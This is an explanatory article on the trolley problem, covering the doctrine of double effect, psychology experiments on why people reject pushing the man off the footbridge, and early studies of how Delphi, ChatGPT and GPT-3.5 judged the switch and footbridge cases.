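# Do language models judge pushing a man off a footbridge worse than diverting a trolley?

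## The two cases and the doctrine of double effect

The trolley problem is a puzzle in moral philosophy about when someone may kill one person to save several others. In the switch case, a runaway trolley is heading for five people who cannot get off the track. A bystander can pull a switch to send it onto a side track, where it will kill one person. In the footbridge case, a trolley is again heading for five people, and the bystander is standing on a bridge over the track next to a very large man. Pushing him off the bridge would kill him, but his body would stop the trolley and save the five.

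In both cases, one person dies and five survive. Yet most people accept pulling the switch and reject the push, and philosophers have argued for half a century over what could justify, or at least explain, the difference. Since 2021, researchers have put the same cases to language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, which learn to produce text from enormous amounts of human writing. It is fairly easy to check whether a model gives the same two verdicts as most people, but much harder to find out which feature of the cases produces them, because of how the cases are built.

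### From Foot's tram to Thomson's footbridge

The trolley problem began as an aside in *The Problem of Abortion and the Doctrine of the Double Effect*, by the British philosopher Philippa Foot (1967). Foot imagined the driver of a runaway tram who can steer from a track with five workmen onto a track with one. She compared him with a judge who can save five hostages from a mob only by framing and executing an innocent man. She expected readers to approve of the driver changing tracks but to be appalled by the judge executing the man, though each would sacrifice one life to save five. Foot explained that the driver will injure somebody whatever he does, so he should injure as few people as he can. The judge would injure one person to help others, and she held that the duty not to injure is stricter than the duty to help.

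Judith Jarvis Thomson, an American philosopher, gave the problem its name and its present form. According to Lillehammer, in the essay collection *The Trolley Problem*, she introduced the man on the footbridge in a 1976 paper. The new case removed the special duties that judges and surgeons have. In a paper also called *The Trolley Problem*, Thomson (1985) replaced the driver with a passer-by at a switch. This change undoes Foot's explanation, because a passer-by who does nothing lets five people die but kills nobody. If killing one is worse than letting five die, he must leave the switch alone, but Thomson thought it clear that he may pull it.

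### The four conditions

An older explanation, which Foot was writing against, is the doctrine of double effect. It holds that harm foreseen as a side effect of a good act can be permissible where the same harm intended as a means is not. A side effect, in this sense, is harm that the agent foresees but that contributes nothing to the good result. Harm as a means is harm through which the good result comes about, so that without it the plan fails. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doctrine of Double Effect* traces the idea to Thomas Aquinas on killing in self-defence and gives a version from 1949, by Joseph Mangan, with four conditions that an act must meet together:

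1. The act in itself is good, or at least morally indifferent.
2. The agent intends the good effect and does not intend the bad one.
3. The bad effect does not produce the good effect.
4. The reason for permitting the bad effect is grave enough to be in proportion to it.

Thomson's test for the third condition is whether the agent could still save the five if the one person went out of existence just before the agent acted. If so, the agent was not using him. In *On Automating the Doctrine of Double Effect*, Govindarajulu and Bringsjord (2017) wrote a similar test in formal logic so that a computer could apply it. Their test deletes every statement that mentions the things involved in the harm, and counts the harm as a means if the good result no longer follows. They concede that the definition is far from perfect, but it gives clear answers in trolley cases.

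Take the switch case. Turning a trolley onto another track is indifferent in itself, and nobody would object if the side track were empty. The bystander aims to get the trolley away from the five and would be delighted if the one man jumped clear. Remove that man from the story and the five still live, so his death is a side effect. Five lives against one meets the demand for proportion. All four conditions hold, and the doctrine permits the diversion. (Not everyone accepts the result. Thomson herself decided in 2008 that the bystander may not pull the switch after all, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy records.)

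In the footbridge case the numbers are the same, so the fourth condition holds again. The third fails because nothing but the large man's body would stop the trolley, and the second fails because the plan therefore requires the trolley to hit him. Even the first is doubtful, because there may be something wrong with the push regardless of its purpose. Thomson argues that toppling a man off a bridge infringes one of his rights even if he is unharmed, whereas a bystander who turns the trolley does not wrong the man on the side track if it happens to miss him.

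A defender of the push might reply that the man's bulk stops the trolley, not his death, so his death is only a side effect. Foot answered a similar argument with a story about cavers trapped behind a fat man stuck in the cave mouth, who dynamite him and plead that they only wanted to blow him into small pieces. She thought the doctrine's own supporters would reject this plea but have trouble saying where to draw the line. Philosophers call this unresolved difficulty the problem of closeness. Warren Quinn proposed one repair, which is to ask whether the agent deliberately involves the victim in order to further a purpose through that involvement, rather than whether the agent intends the death. Pushing the man off the bridge involves him in this way, while diverting the trolley does not so involve the man on the side track.

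### The loop case

Thomson's 1985 article also contains the case that has been hardest to reconcile with the doctrine. In the loop case, the side track curves back to the five. The one person on it is heavy enough to stop the trolley. If he were not there, the trolley would continue around and kill the five from the other side.

The act and the numbers are the same as in the plain switch case, so the first and fourth conditions have the same result. But without the man on the track, the five would die even if the trolley were diverted. Hitting him is therefore as much a means of saving them as it is in the footbridge case, and the doctrine, applied strictly, forbids the diversion.

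Many people accept diverting the trolley in the loop case anyway. Thomson granted that some are more uncomfortable with the loop than with the plain switch, but she could not believe that an extra bit of track makes a major moral difference. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord report that most philosophers consider the loop diversion permissible, and cite a 2007 experiment by Marc Hauser and colleagues in which ordinary people did too. Anyone who accepts the loop diversion but rejects the push needs a different or additional objection to the push.

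Foot had already found a case where the doctrine fails in the opposite direction. Suppose a hospital can save five patients by manufacturing a gas, but the process will release lethal fumes into the room of a sixth patient who cannot be moved. His death would be a side effect, since it helps no one, yet Foot thought it would be wrong to make the gas. Together, the two cases suggest that the distinction between means and side effect does not match the moral verdicts.

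The philosopher Frances Kamm tried to defend the view that diverting the trolley is permissible in the loop case with a doctrine of triple effect. The doctrine distinguishes acting in order that an effect occur from acting because it will occur, and counts only the former as intending the effect. On her account, someone who diverts the trolley in the loop case does so because it will hit the one man, but not in order that it hit him. Liao (2008), in *The Loop Case and Kamm’s Doctrine of Triple Effect*, doubts that the distinction applies. Kamm treats the agent's goal as stopping the trolley from hitting the five from the front, and the threat from behind as a separate, later problem. Liao points out that being hit from behind is just as lethal, so the natural description of the goal is to keep the trolley off the five altogether, and hitting the man is then a means to that goal. The objection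 seems right, though it leaves the verdict on the loop case as puzzling as before.

### Everything else that differs

Double effect picks out one contrast between the switch and footbridge cases. There are several more, and they all change at once:

- The collision with the one man is a means of saving the five in the footbridge case and a side effect in the switch case.
- The push uses personal force, which is force from the agent's own muscles acting on the victim, directly or through a rigid object such as a pole. At the switch the agent's muscles move only a lever.
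- The push involves contact, meaning that the agent's body touches the victim's. Shoving the man with a pole would be personal force without contact.
- Pulling the switch redirects a danger that already exists. The push can look like the start of a new one, since the man on the bridge was safe until somebody shoved him. Thomson rejects that description: in her view both agents take the thing that threatens five and make it threaten one.
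- The man on the side track is already on the rails, while the man on the bridge is only watching. Foot allowed that it may matter whether the victim was uninvolved in the disaster to begin with.

Thomson's 1985 solution combined two of these considerations. An agent may redirect a threat from five people to one, provided that the means themselves do not infringe a right of the one. This permits diverting the trolley in the switch and loop cases but forbids pushing the man off the footbridge.

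The wording of the two stories also often differs. In *Metaethical Perspectives on 'Benchmarking' AI Ethics*, LaCroix and Luccioni (2022) print a switch case in which the five are tied to the track and the deaths are guaranteed. Their footbridge case includes neither detail. A reader might therefore refuse to push the man because they doubt that one body can stop a trolley, not because they think pushing is wrong.

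So a person who accepts the switch and rejects the push may be reacting to any item on the list, or to several together, and the two verdicts don't show which. Separating the explanations takes further cases that change one feature and keep the others fixed. Thomson described a case in which the large man is leaning on a low handrail, and the bystander need only wobble it to make him fall onto the track. This removes the shove and the touch, but his body still stops the trolley, and she judged it no better than shoving him. That is one philosopher's intuition, but psychologists have since put variants of this kind to large numbers of people.

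### Measuring the gap in people and in models

Tamura, Ishibashi and colleagues (2026) provide a recent human baseline in *Large Language Model Counterarguments in Older Adults*. They asked 130 people in Japan whether sacrificing one person to save five was appropriate. Each participant rated both cases on a scale from 1 to 6, in an order that varied from person to person, and the researchers counted 4 and above as acceptance. In the switch case, 84 people (64.61%) accepted the sacrifice, and in the footbridge case, 35 (26.92%) did.

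The unusual sample consists of 56 university students aged 19 to 28 and 74 people aged 65 to 83, with nobody in between. The two age groups did not differ significantly on either case, which is somewhat reassuring. With 130 people, chance could move either percentage by about eight points up or down. The opinions were also not very firm. In each case, about a third of the participants changed sides after reading an opposing argument generated by ChatGPT. The percentages here are from before they read it.

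A language model generates its verdict anew each time it is asked about a case. Given a piece of text, the prompt, it computes how probable each possible next word or fragment of a word is. The software picks one according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the process. Because of this picking, known as sampling, the same prompt can produce a yes on one occasion and a no on the next. To get a comparable figure, a researcher therefore writes out the case, usually requires one of two answers, sends the same prompt many times and counts the results. LaCroix and Luccioni's versions have this forced form, with "two (and only two) options", although they argue that such dilemmas cannot test whether an AI system is ethical, because by design they have no right answer. This objection does not affect a count of which answers a model gives.

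Developers also put models through post-training, which comes after a model has learned to predict text and shapes how it answers and what it declines. A chatbot may therefore refuse to choose, or list considerations on both sides and stop there, even when the prompt demands a single word. The yes rate is the share of all answers that accept sacrificing the one, with refusals left in the total. The switch–footbridge gap is then a subtraction, in percentage points:

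gap = yes rate in the switch case − yes rate in the footbridge case

For the people whom Tamura and colleagues tested, that is 64.61 − 26.92, or 37.69 points.

Refusals can distort the result. In a hypothetical example, a model gives 70 yeses, 20 noes and 10 refusals in the switch case, and 30 yeses, 30 noes and 40 refusals in the footbridge case. The gap in yes rates is 40 points if refusals are counted, but 28 points if they are excluded, because the rates become 78% and 50%. Human and model percentages also measure different things. A figure of 65% from 130 people reflects how much they disagree with one another, while the same figure from one model asked 130 times reflects how consistently it answers one question.

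A model that only counted deaths would accept the sacrifice in the switch, footbridge and loop cases alike, since one death is fewer than five in each. Its yes rate would be 100% throughout and its gap zero. LaCroix and Luccioni attribute the same answers on the switch and the footbridge to certain forms of utilitarianism, the theory that the right act is the one with the best consequences. Other simple rules predict other patterns:

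| What decides the answer | Switch | Footbridge | Loop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of deaths only | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Harm as a means | Yes | No | No |
| Personal force or contact | Yes | No | Yes |
| Any act that kills | No | No | No |

A gap of zero could come from a model that counts deaths or from one that rejects every act that kills, which is an extreme form of omission bias (judging a harmful act worse than an equally harmful failure to act). The yes rates distinguish the two, since they would be high in both cases for the first model and low in both for the second. A large gap could come from a rule against harm as a means or from a rule against pushing. The loop case helps distinguish these rules because it involves harm as a means without pushing. It cannot separate the effect of personal force from that of contact, since the person at the switch uses neither on the victim.

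## What drives the human verdicts: experiments from 2001 to 2022

Psychologists have tested which feature of the footbridge case makes people reject pushing the man. In *An fMRI Investigation of Emotional Engagement in Moral Judgment*, Greene, Sommerville and colleagues (2001) proposed that the thought of pushing him provokes a strong emotional reaction. They scanned the brains of two groups of nine people, who each read 60 dilemmas and said whether an action was appropriate. The team had classed 21 of the moral dilemmas as "personal", including the footbridge case, and 19 as "impersonal", including the switch case. In a personal dilemma, the action would seriously injure a particular person or group and would do more than deflect an existing threat onto somebody else.

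People considering personal dilemmas showed more activity in brain areas associated with emotion and less in areas associated with working memory. Greene explains this with a dual-process account of moral judgment, in which an automatic emotional reaction counts against harming the one person, while slower, deliberate reasoning about harms and benefits favours saving the five. On this account, most people refuse to push the man off the footbridge because the emotional reaction is strong, while the reaction to diverting the trolley is weak enough that reasoning usually decides.

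The original evidence was thin, partly because the two sets of dilemmas differed in far more than emotional force. The 2001 team had also reported that people who accepted a personal harm took longer to answer, as if they had to override an impulse. But in *Notes on “The Normative Insignificance of Neuroscience” by Selim Berker*, Greene (2010) conceded that analysing the response times dilemma by dilemma would have shown that they added no support. He pointed to better evidence gathered since. In a 2008 experiment, a distracting second task interfered with judgments in favour of the greater good but not with deontological judgments, which put a duty or a right first. Three laboratories, in Los Angeles, Iowa and Bologna, also tested neurological patients and confirmed the account's prediction that people with blunted emotional responses would more often accept a personal harm for the greater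 good.

None of this identifies what triggers the emotion. Greene (2009), in *Dual-process morality and the personal/impersonal distinction*, stressed that the dual-process account could be right even if his first attempt to describe the trigger was wrong.

### Matched pairs

Cushman, Young and Hauser (2006), in *The Role of Conscious Reasoning and Intuition in Moral Judgment*, wrote 18 pairs of cases, each pair differing in a single feature. Six pairs compared a harmful act with a harmful omission, six compared harm as a means with harm as a side effect, and six compared harm with and without contact. The 332 participants, mostly from English-speaking countries, rated each choice on a website from 1 (forbidden) through 4 (permissible) to 7 (obligatory). Four of the stories involve a runaway boxcar:

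- Frank pushes a man off a footbridge so that his body slows the boxcar and saves five people.
- Evan pulls a lever that drops the man off the footbridge, for the same purpose.
- Jeff could pull a lever to keep the man from falling, but lets him fall, again so that his body slows the boxcar.
- Dennis pulls a lever that diverts the boxcar onto a side track. The same lever happens to drop a man in front of it there, which does nothing to help the five.

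Participants rated Frank's push 1.07 points lower than Evan's lever pull, and Evan's lever pull 0.70 points lower than Jeff's omission. They also rated Evan's action 0.50 points lower than Dennis's, although both men pull a lever and both drop a man to his death. Across all the stories, 17 of the 18 pairs showed a statistically significant difference in the expected direction, but the sizes varied greatly. The effect of contact ranged from 0.07 standard deviations in one pair to 0.62 in two others, and the effect of harm as a means ranged from 0.15 to 0.70.

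The researchers then asked people to explain why they had judged paired stories differently. They accepted any explanation that named a real difference between the stories and could account for the answers. For acts against omissions, 81% of the explanations passed this lenient test, and for contact 60% did. For means against side effects, only 32% passed, and in 22% people said they were unsure how to justify their answers. Many could identify contact as the difference but then rejected it as a justification. "I guess I was fooled by the line-pulling seeming more passive", one participant wrote. People's explanations are therefore weak evidence of what produced their verdicts, especially when the means distinction is involved.

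### A man or a heavy object on the loop

The largest of the early experiments, which included the loop case, was reported by Hauser, Cushman and colleagues in *A Dissociation Between Moral Judgments and Justifications* (2007). About 5,000 visitors to a website answered questions between September 2003 and January 2004. The researchers compared only each visitor's first answer, to keep one story from influencing the next. In the switch case, 89% thought it permissible for a passenger to turn a train onto a side track. In the footbridge case, 11% thought it permissible to shove a heavy man off the bridge. The gap of 78 points was about double what Tamura and colleagues later measured in Japan. It appeared in every age, sex, education and religious group large enough to test, though 2,218 of the 2,646 people in this comparison were American.

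In the second pair, Ned and Oscar can each throw a switch that sends the train temporarily onto a side track. On Ned's track stands a man heavy enough to slow the train. On Oscar's, a man stands in front of a heavy object that would slow the train just as well without him. In both stories, one man dies, five are saved and nobody is pushed. Throwing the switch was approved by 56% in Ned's case, where the man's body saves the five, and by 72% in Oscar's, where the man's death is a side effect.

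Sixteen points is a modest difference compared with 78, and a majority still approved of using the man as a means. The comparison is also flawed because Ned's story describes the man himself as a "heavy object", while Oscar's does not. This wording may have made readers less comfortable with his death. Greene, Cushman and colleagues (2009), in *Pushing Moral Buttons*, attributed the difference to it. They found almost no difference between their own versions of the two stories, which received average ratings of 5.89 and 5.85 out of 9.

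Small differences like this can also easily disappear when the same person judges both stories. Only 5.8% of Hauser and colleagues' participants gave Ned and Oscar different verdicts in a single session. The researchers later contacted people whose answer to one story left a split verdict possible. About 20 weeks after the first question, 33% of the 207 who replied gave split verdicts. Just 3 of the 23 usable explanations from those who split named a difference that could account for their answers. Bartels (2008) found a similar pattern with acts and omissions. When people evaluated both choices together, their approval depended on the total harm but not on whether the harm was done or allowed.

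### Mikhail's moral grammar

John Mikhail, a legal scholar and one of Hauser's co-authors, used an analogy to language in *Universal Moral Grammar* (2007) to explain how people can follow a distinction they cannot state. Fluent speakers notice at once that a sentence is ungrammatical, though few can give the rule it breaks. Mikhail proposed that people judge actions by unconscious rules in much the same way.

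Trolley stories don't label harms as means or side effects, so on Mikhail's account the mind has to infer which they are. It first puts the events in order and traces which cause which, then marks the good and bad effects. Next it infers the agent's goal, which it assumes by default is the good effect. It treats anything on the causal path to that goal as a means and anything that branches off the path as a side effect. Finally, it checks the result against rules like those in law, such as a prohibition on intentional battery (harmful contact without consent) and the doctrine of double effect. In the footbridge case, the battery is a means because it lies on the path to saving the five. In the switch case, the trolley's collision with the one man is a side effect because it branches off after the five are already safe.

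The account fits people's difficulty in explaining their judgments, and the evidence, noted by Cushman and Greene (2011), that some of these patterns of judgment are in place by early childhood. But the rules may not belong to a special moral faculty. Cushman and Young (2011) showed that the distinctions between means and side effect, and between act and omission, also affect how people represent events in non-moral terms. They concluded that both distinctions enter moral judgment from more general thinking about causes and intentions.

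A grammar built from legal categories faces a more direct difficulty, which is that it gives no special weight to muscular force. Shoving a man off a bridge and releasing a trapdoor under him are both intentional battery, and both use him to stop the trolley, so under this grammar people should find them about equally bad.

### Hands, a pole and a trapdoor

Greene and colleagues tested this in 2009. They approached people in public places in New York and Boston and paid them three dollars each. Each participant read one version of a story in which Joe can save five railway workmen by making a sixth, who wears a heavy backpack, fall from a footbridge into the trolley's path. Participants answered yes or no to whether the act was morally acceptable, then rated its acceptability from 1 to 9, with 9 the most acceptable.

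| How the workman falls | People | Contact | Personal force | Average rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joe pushes him by hand | 154 | Yes | Yes | 3.89 |
| Joe pushes him with a pole | 72 | No | Yes | 4.15 |
| Joe opens a trapdoor with a switch beside him | 160 | No | No | 5.14 |
| Joe opens the trapdoor from a distance | 82 | No | No | 5.02 |

The pole raised the rating by only 0.26 points, and moving the trapdoor switch away from the victim changed it by 0.12 points. Chance could easily produce either difference. But the rating rose by 0.99 points, or 0.40 standard deviations, between the pole and the nearby trapdoor, where the difference is personal force. The yes-or-no answers followed the same pattern.

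Contact had seemed important in 2006 because Cushman and colleagues' pairs often changed contact and personal force together. Frank, for example, touches and shoves the man, while Evan does neither. Greene and colleagues checked this in another setting with one of the 2006 stories, in which a speedboat must lose a passenger to reach five drowning swimmers. On the seven-point scale, ratings from 91 people averaged 2.28 for pushing the passenger out by hand, 2.33 for pushing him with an oar and 3.3 for accelerating so that he tumbles off the back. With groups this small, the study could have missed a slight effect of contact, but that effect would have to be much smaller than the effect of personal force.

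The researchers also checked whether people reject the push because they doubt that a body can stop a trolley. They excluded participants who said they could not suspend disbelief, asked the rest how likely Joe's act was to work as described, and adjusted the ratings in the table for the answers. People who expected a worse outcome did give lower ratings, but according to Greene's 2010 notes, the adjustment narrows the difference between the switch and footbridge ratings by only about 10%.

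### When personal force matters

In all four versions of Joe's story, the workman's body stops the trolley. Greene and colleagues therefore ran a further experiment, with 366 people, to see whether personal force would matter when the victim's body isn't used to stop the trolley. Two of its four stories were the loop case and a version of it with a heavy weight behind the man. In the other two, Joe must cross a narrow footbridge, where a man is in his way, to reach a switch that will divert the trolley. In one, Joe runs and knocks the man off the bridge as he passes. In the other, he has to push the man aside, which also sends him over the edge.

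| | Coded as harm as a means | Coded as side effect |
|---|---|---|
| No personal force | Loop: 5.89 | Loop with weight: 5.85 |
| Personal force | Pushing the man aside: 4.98 | Running into him: 6.25 |

The one exception is the story in which running into the man involves contact and personal force, yet people rated it at least as acceptable as throwing a switch. This is the best single reason to doubt that bodily contact, or even the use of muscle, is objectionable in itself. Using a man as a means at the switch did not lower the ratings either. People disliked the combination of personal force and using a man as a means, so the effect of each factor depends on whether the other is present.

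The coding of the fourth story is questionable. By Thomson's 1985 test, the man Joe pushes aside is not a means, because Joe would reach the switch more easily if the man were not there. Greene and colleagues acknowledge that the plan requires the push but, strictly speaking, not the harm. Their result might be better described as an aversion to a deliberate shove that injures someone, whether or not the injury serves a purpose.

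In a second analysis, which does not rely on that story, the researchers sorted 19 of Cushman and colleagues' dilemmas by the same two features. When the agent used personal force, the average rating was 2.92 out of 7 for harm as a means and 4.53 for harm as a side effect, a difference of 1.61. Without personal force, the averages were 3.58 and 4.25, a difference of 0.67. Only three of the 19 dilemmas combined harm as a means with personal force, so the exact figures deserve little weight. They do suggest that the distinction between means and side effects has some influence of its own, which personal force strengthens.

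Greene and colleagues suggested that people have a mental check that rejects any plan to reach a goal by harming someone with one's own muscles. In *Solving the Trolley Problem*, Greene (2016) called the two-factor explanation approximate and listed results it doesn't explain. People rated diverting the trolley in the loop case more acceptable than opening the trapdoor, although both use a man as a means without personal force, possibly because dropping someone from a bridge injures him before any trolley arrives. People also recoil from firing a fake gun at someone, which takes no more muscle than flicking a switch.

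### From single studies to many countries

By the mid-2010s, some laboratories had found that people judged harm as a means differently from harm as a side effect even without personal force, and others had not. Feltz and May (2017), in *The Means/Side-Effect Distinction in Moral Cognition*, pooled 101 published and unpublished results from 24,058 participants. Overall, people judged harm as a means more harshly than harm as a side effect. The size of the difference depended mainly on whether the agent harmed the victim through personal contact, which in these stories usually came with personal force. This agrees with the interaction in the 2009 experiments, though a pooled analysis cannot separate contact from force as cleanly as the story in which Joe uses a pole.

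Nearly all the early participants were American or British. Awad, Dsouza and colleagues (2020) put the switch, loop and footbridge cases to online volunteers in *Universals and Variations in Moral Decisions Made in 42 Countries by 70,000 Participants*. The sacrifice was accepted by 81% in the switch case, 72% in the loop case and 51% in the footbridge case. The order was the same in every country, although the rates varied. The 30-point gap between the switch and footbridge cases is far smaller than Hauser's 78 points, mostly because about half of these volunteers accepted pushing the man. Both samples were people who had chosen to visit a website about moral dilemmas, so neither study's percentages are a safe estimate for the general population.

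Bago, Kovacs and colleagues (2022) repeated the 2009 experiments with 27,502 people in 45 countries, in *Situational Factors Shape Moral Judgements in the Trolley Dilemma in Eastern, Southern and Western Countries in a Culturally Diverse Sample*. Personal force lowered approval in all three groups of countries. The interaction between personal force and harm as a means appeared clearly in the Western group. In the Eastern and Southern groups, the evidence for this interaction depended on which participants the researchers excluded, so it remains uncertain whether it is universal.

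Approval of diverting the trolley is less uniform than textbook accounts suggest. Hao, Liu and Li (2015), in *Latent Fairness in Adults’ Relationship-Based Moral Judgments*, gave 65 Chinese students a milder version in which a rolling ball would badly hurt people instead of killing them. Only about half would divert it towards a stranger, and significantly fewer than half would push a stranger in its way. Professional philosophers also disagree. In a 2020 survey on PhilPeople, an online directory of philosophers, 63% of respondents leaned towards diverting the trolley (*Trolley problem*) and 22% towards pushing the man (*Footbridge*).

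### What a yes shows about the person who gives it

Psychologists often call approval of the sacrifice a "utilitarian" judgment. Kahane, Everett and colleagues (2015) objected to what the label implies in *'Utilitarian' Judgments in Sacrificial Moral Dilemmas Do Not Reflect Impartial Concern for the Greater Good*. A person might accept the push because five lives matter more than one, or because harming a stranger does not trouble them much. In four studies, people who approved of the sacrifice more often scored higher on psychopathic traits, were more inclined to endorse self-interest and gave less to charity. They were no more likely than others to think people should make sacrifices for distant people in need. Hao and Liu (2016), in *A Mind-Reader Does Not Always Have Deontological Moral Judgments and Prosocial Behavior*, cite three further studies that link psychopathic traits to approval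 of the sacrifice.

Conway, Goldstein-Greenwood, Greene and colleagues (2018) replied in *Sacrificial Utilitarian Judgments Do Reflect Concern for the Greater Good*. They call a judgment utilitarian if it favours the greater good, whatever the person's motive. They also added dilemmas in which the harm would not produce a better outcome, so that aversion to harm and concern for outcomes would both lead people to reject it. By comparing responses to these and the usual dilemmas, they estimated the two tendencies separately. People with more antisocial traits had a weaker aversion to harm but not a stronger concern for outcomes. Philosophers who described themselves as consequentialists were especially likely to accept the sacrifice.

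The reply shows that some people say yes out of concern for the five, but Kahane is still right that, in practice, a single yes does not show which tendency produced it. The same is true of a yes from a language model, so a high yes rate in the footbridge case alone would not establish that the model gives weight to saving more lives.

### The pattern to look for in a model

If a model judges these cases as people do, its yes rate should be highest in the switch case, somewhat lower in the loop case and clearly lower for the push. The rate should change little if the agent pushes with a pole instead of his hands. It should rise noticeably if a trapdoor replaces the pole, but not to the level of the switch case. If the agent knocks a man off a bridge while running to the switch, the yes rate should be about the same as in the loop case, despite the contact and the force. If the yes rate were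 equally low for the shove and the accidental collision, the model would be reacting to bodily force regardless of its purpose.

The size of the gap is a less reliable guide. It ranges from 30 to 78 points in the human samples here, and in a model it also depends on how consistently the model gives the same answer.

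## The first systems tested: Delphi and early ChatGPT, 2021 to 2023

Researchers first gave language models the switch and footbridge cases in the early 2020s, using systems that are now mostly of historical interest. Some of these systems accepted the switch more readily than the push. But the tests were cruder than the human experiments, and in one of the best known, the researchers never gave the model either case.

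### Delphi

Delphi was a research system that the Allen Institute for AI put online in October 2021. Anyone could type in a short description of an act and get back a moral verdict. Jiang, Hwang and colleagues (2021, *Can Machines Learn Morality?*) built it from T5-11B, a Google language model that already had extra training on common-sense questions, by training the model further on 1.7 million human judgments of everyday situations. Most of the judgments came from people paid to do small tasks online. The situations came from sources such as the advice column Dear Abby and a Reddit forum where people ask whether they have behaved badly.

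Delphi's developers wanted it to learn from examples which acts people approve of, and to extend the pattern to new ones. They did not program any moral principle into it. Delphi answered that killing a bear is wrong, killing a bear to save a child is okay, and killing a bear to please a child is wrong. On judgments held back from training, it matched the crowdworkers' label 92.8% of the time, compared with 60.2% for GPT-3, a general-purpose model from OpenAI. The final version of the work, *Investigating machine moral judgement through the Delphi experiment* (Jiang, Hwang and colleagues, 2025), reports 79.5% for the later GPT-4. These scores mostly concern acts like ignoring a phone call or mowing the lawn late at night, so they are weak evidence of how Delphi would judge killing one person to save five.

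### A prediction that failed

Fraser, Kiritchenko and Balkır (2022), in *Does Moral Code Have a Moral Code?*, asked whether Delphi had learned any general principle from these examples. They could query it only through the public website, which returned a label (good, bad or neutral) and a short phrase.

Delphi's developers had already shown that it rated running over one person to save four as more acceptable than running over four to save one. Fraser and colleagues point out that this ranking is uninformative. Someone who counts deaths would agree with it, and so would someone who thinks both acts are wrong but the second is worse. These two people would disagree about whether the first act is acceptable at all.

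To find out, the researchers adapted the Oxford Utilitarianism Scale, a questionnaire of nine statements that measures two attitudes. Impartial beneficence is the belief that everyone's welfare counts equally, and instrumental harm is the belief that harming some people can be justified by a greater good. Delphi endorsed every act that expressed impartial beneficence and none that expressed instrumental harm. For example, it labelled it wrong to torture an innocent person to stop a bomb that would kill hundreds. But it labelled refusing to torture the person as neutral rather than right, with the phrase "It's expected".

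From these answers, the researchers predicted that Delphi would reject pulling the switch. They described a runaway streetcar heading for five workers and a switch that would send it onto a track "where only one man will be killed", and asked, "Should you pull the switch?" But Delphi answered, "It's ok." For the footbridge case, they placed the reader on a bridge near a large man whose body would stop the streetcar, and asked, "Should you push him?" Delphi answered, "It's not ok."

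The researchers also tested Delphi on eight other stories that the psychologists Crone and Laham had used in 2015, including *Hospital*, *Submarine*, *Burning Building* and *Crying Baby*. In each story, one person is sacrificed for the good of the rest. Delphi judged the sacrifice wrong in all eight, so the switch was the only one of the ten sacrifices it accepted.

The nine rejections are weaker evidence of a principle than they look, because Delphi called many things wrong. Fraser and colleagues gave it 16 breaches of social convention that people consider odd but harmless, and it condemned 11, including putting ketchup on a chicken Caesar salad. It also condemned all five disgusting but harmless acts they tested, although they had expected more tolerance. A system this ready to disapprove might reject most stories about killing somebody, whatever the details, but that would not explain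 why Delphi approved of using the switch.

### The violent-wording hypothesis

Fraser and colleagues suggest that Delphi may have rejected the push because "push him" is more directly violent than "pull the switch". This was an early form of the idea that any language model's verdict depends on the words in the story rather than the structure of the act.

The idea is plausible for Delphi because much of its training material consisted of short phrases that name an act, each with a verdict attached. "Pulling a switch" is an innocent phrase, while "pushing a man onto the tracks" describes an assault. The two prompts also end by naming just the act, without mentioning the five lives at stake. If Delphi's verdict depended mostly on that last phrase, it would accept the switch and reject the push without detecting that the man on the bridge is used as a means and the man on the track is not.

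Delphi's other answers count against the simplest explanation, that any violent word made it answer no. A stated benefit could evidently outweigh even a very violent word. "Killing" is more violent than "pushing", yet Delphi accepted killing a bear once the purpose was to save a child. The 2025 article *Moral disagreement and the limits of AI value alignment* includes a starker example from Delphi's developers, in which Delphi called performing genocide wrong, but okay "if it creates jobs".

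The same examples make a looser version of the hypothesis more credible, since they show how easily incidental phrasing could reverse a verdict. Delphi said that torturing a cat "in secret" was cruel, but that doing it "if others don't see it" was okay. Fraser and colleagues found similar instability. Delphi disagreed both that an act can never be wrong if it follows the traditions of society and that such an act may be wrong. In much of their questionnaire work, they guarded against this by phrasing each item in ten ways and combining the answers, but they gave each trolley case only one phrasing.

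A direct test would describe the same events in different words. For instance, the footbridge question could ask whether to "use the man to stop the streetcar", and the switch question whether to "crush the man on the side track". The hypothesis would gain support if Delphi's verdicts changed with the wording. If Delphi still accepted the switch and rejected the push, something else would have to explain the difference. Fraser and colleagues did not run such a test, and they offer the explanation only as a possibility.

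### Asking ChatGPT in its second week

OpenAI released ChatGPT at the end of November 2022. On 14 December, Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl asked it for moral advice, starting a new conversation for each question. In one prompt they asked, "Would it be right to sacrifice one person to save five others?" In another, they asked what to do when the choice was between letting five people die and sacrificing someone else. ChatGPT sometimes argued for the sacrifice and sometimes against it. They concluded in *ChatGPT’s inconsistent moral advice influences users’ judgment* (2023) that it had no firm moral stance.

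The researchers kept three answers on each side and showed them to people who then judged either the switch or the footbridge case. Among the 767 participants who correctly recalled the advice and its source, the advice shifted judgments in both cases and reversed the majority view on the footbridge. Yet 80% of participants said they would have made the same judgment without it.

Only the human participants in the experiment saw the two trolley cases. The questions to ChatGPT were about sacrificing one person to save five in general and mentioned no switch, bridge or push, so the experiment could not show whether ChatGPT judges the two cases differently.

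The contradictory advice also does not rule out a gap between the two cases. A model might approve of diverting the trolley in 80% of conversations and of pushing the man in 20%. It would then contradict itself on both cases and still show a gap of 60 percentage points. Krügel and colleagues do not report how often ChatGPT took each side, or whether the same prompt produced both answers, so the contradictions could have come from the changes in wording or from the random sampling of words.

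### A measured gap in GPT-3.5

Park, Schoenegger and Zhu (2023), in *Diminished Diversity-of-Thought in a Standard Large Language Model*, measured a gap between the switch and footbridge cases. They tested text-davinci-003, a model from OpenAI's GPT-3.5 family, on 14 psychology studies that Many Labs 2, a large replication project, had earlier repeated with people. One was Hauser and colleagues' 2007 comparison of the two cases. Park and colleagues ran the survey 1,030 times, required a single-letter answer to each question, and discarded runs that produced anything else.

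| Who answered | Switch permissible | Push permissible | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| People, Hauser and colleagues | 89% | 11% | 78 points |
| People, Many Labs 2 | 71% | 17% | 54 points |
| text-davinci-003 | 36% | 0% | 36 points |

Like most people, the model judged pushing the man worse than diverting the trolley, but in nearly two-thirds of the runs it judged diverting the trolley impermissible too, which most people don't. Its answers fit a rule against every act that kills better than a rule of minimizing deaths, though it made an exception for the switch in a sizeable share of runs.

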